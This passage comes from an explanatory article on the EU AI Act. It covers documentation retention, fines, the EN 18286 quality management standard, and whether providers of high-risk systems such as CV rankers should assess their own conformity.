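Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, but it does not expressly cover the data sets or the model. If the provider deletes a test set in the second year, an authority that investigates in the fifth year can read the report but not repeat the test. The provider should keep the test data and model for as long as data protection law and its contracts allow.

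Fines for breaching the provider's or deployer's duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for giving authorities or notified bodies incorrect or misleading information is €7.5 million or 1%, again whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower amount applies in both cases. Each country decides whether and how much to fine public authorities, so a city or police force might pay nothing.

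### What EN 18286 covers

EN 18286 is the standard for the quality management system in Article 17. That article requires written procedures for, among other things:

- complying with the Act and managing changes to the system;
- designing, developing and testing it;
- managing data and risks;
- monitoring the system after sale and reporting serious incidents;
- keeping records and communicating with authorities;
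- assigning responsibilities to managers and staff.

A provider that follows the standard is presumed to conform with Article 17, but not with Articles 10, 14 or 15. Suppose the maker of the CV ranker has a written procedure for bias tests, trained testers and a complete archive. Its quality system could meet the standard even if its limit for bias allowed a 20-point difference between women and men. The standard helps with the first of the three checks in a self-assessment, but the company still has to show that the ranker is good enough. A certificate for EN 18286 is evidence about the company's organisation, so a customer should ask for the test results separately.

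### Should providers mark their own work?

Self-assessment lets a company choose the test, set the limit and decide whether its system has passed, so even an honest company may choose a limit that the system can easily meet.

One argument for self-assessment is that makers of toys and most machinery have long assessed their own products in the EU. Outside assessment of every CV ranker would cost small companies a lot and could overwhelm the notified bodies. Providers also have to write down their limits in advance, and authorities can check the file and impose fines.

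The comparison with toys is weak, because toy makers can follow standards with actual numbers, such as how much lead a toy may release. The deterrent may also be weak for small companies. If a company has a turnover of €10 million, its maximum fine for breaching a provider's duties is €300,000. Suppose proper testing costs €200,000. The company would save money by skipping the tests unless the chance of the maximum fine were above two in three. (It could also lose customers, face lawsuits or have to withdraw the product, so the real incentive to test is stronger.)

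A notified body could find a wrong calculation or test data that had leaked into training if every system were sent to one. Without a standard, though, it would have little more basis than the provider for deciding whether a 5-point difference is acceptable.

More openness about limits would help with that. Providers of most Annex III systems must publish their instructions for use in an EU database, where customers and researchers can compare the declared accuracy of competing products. Future sandboxes could also help, because a bill that the Spanish government approved in May 2026 requires authorities responsible for fundamental rights to take part in them. If those authorities published the limits they considered reasonable for each use, a provider with a much laxer limit would have to explain why.
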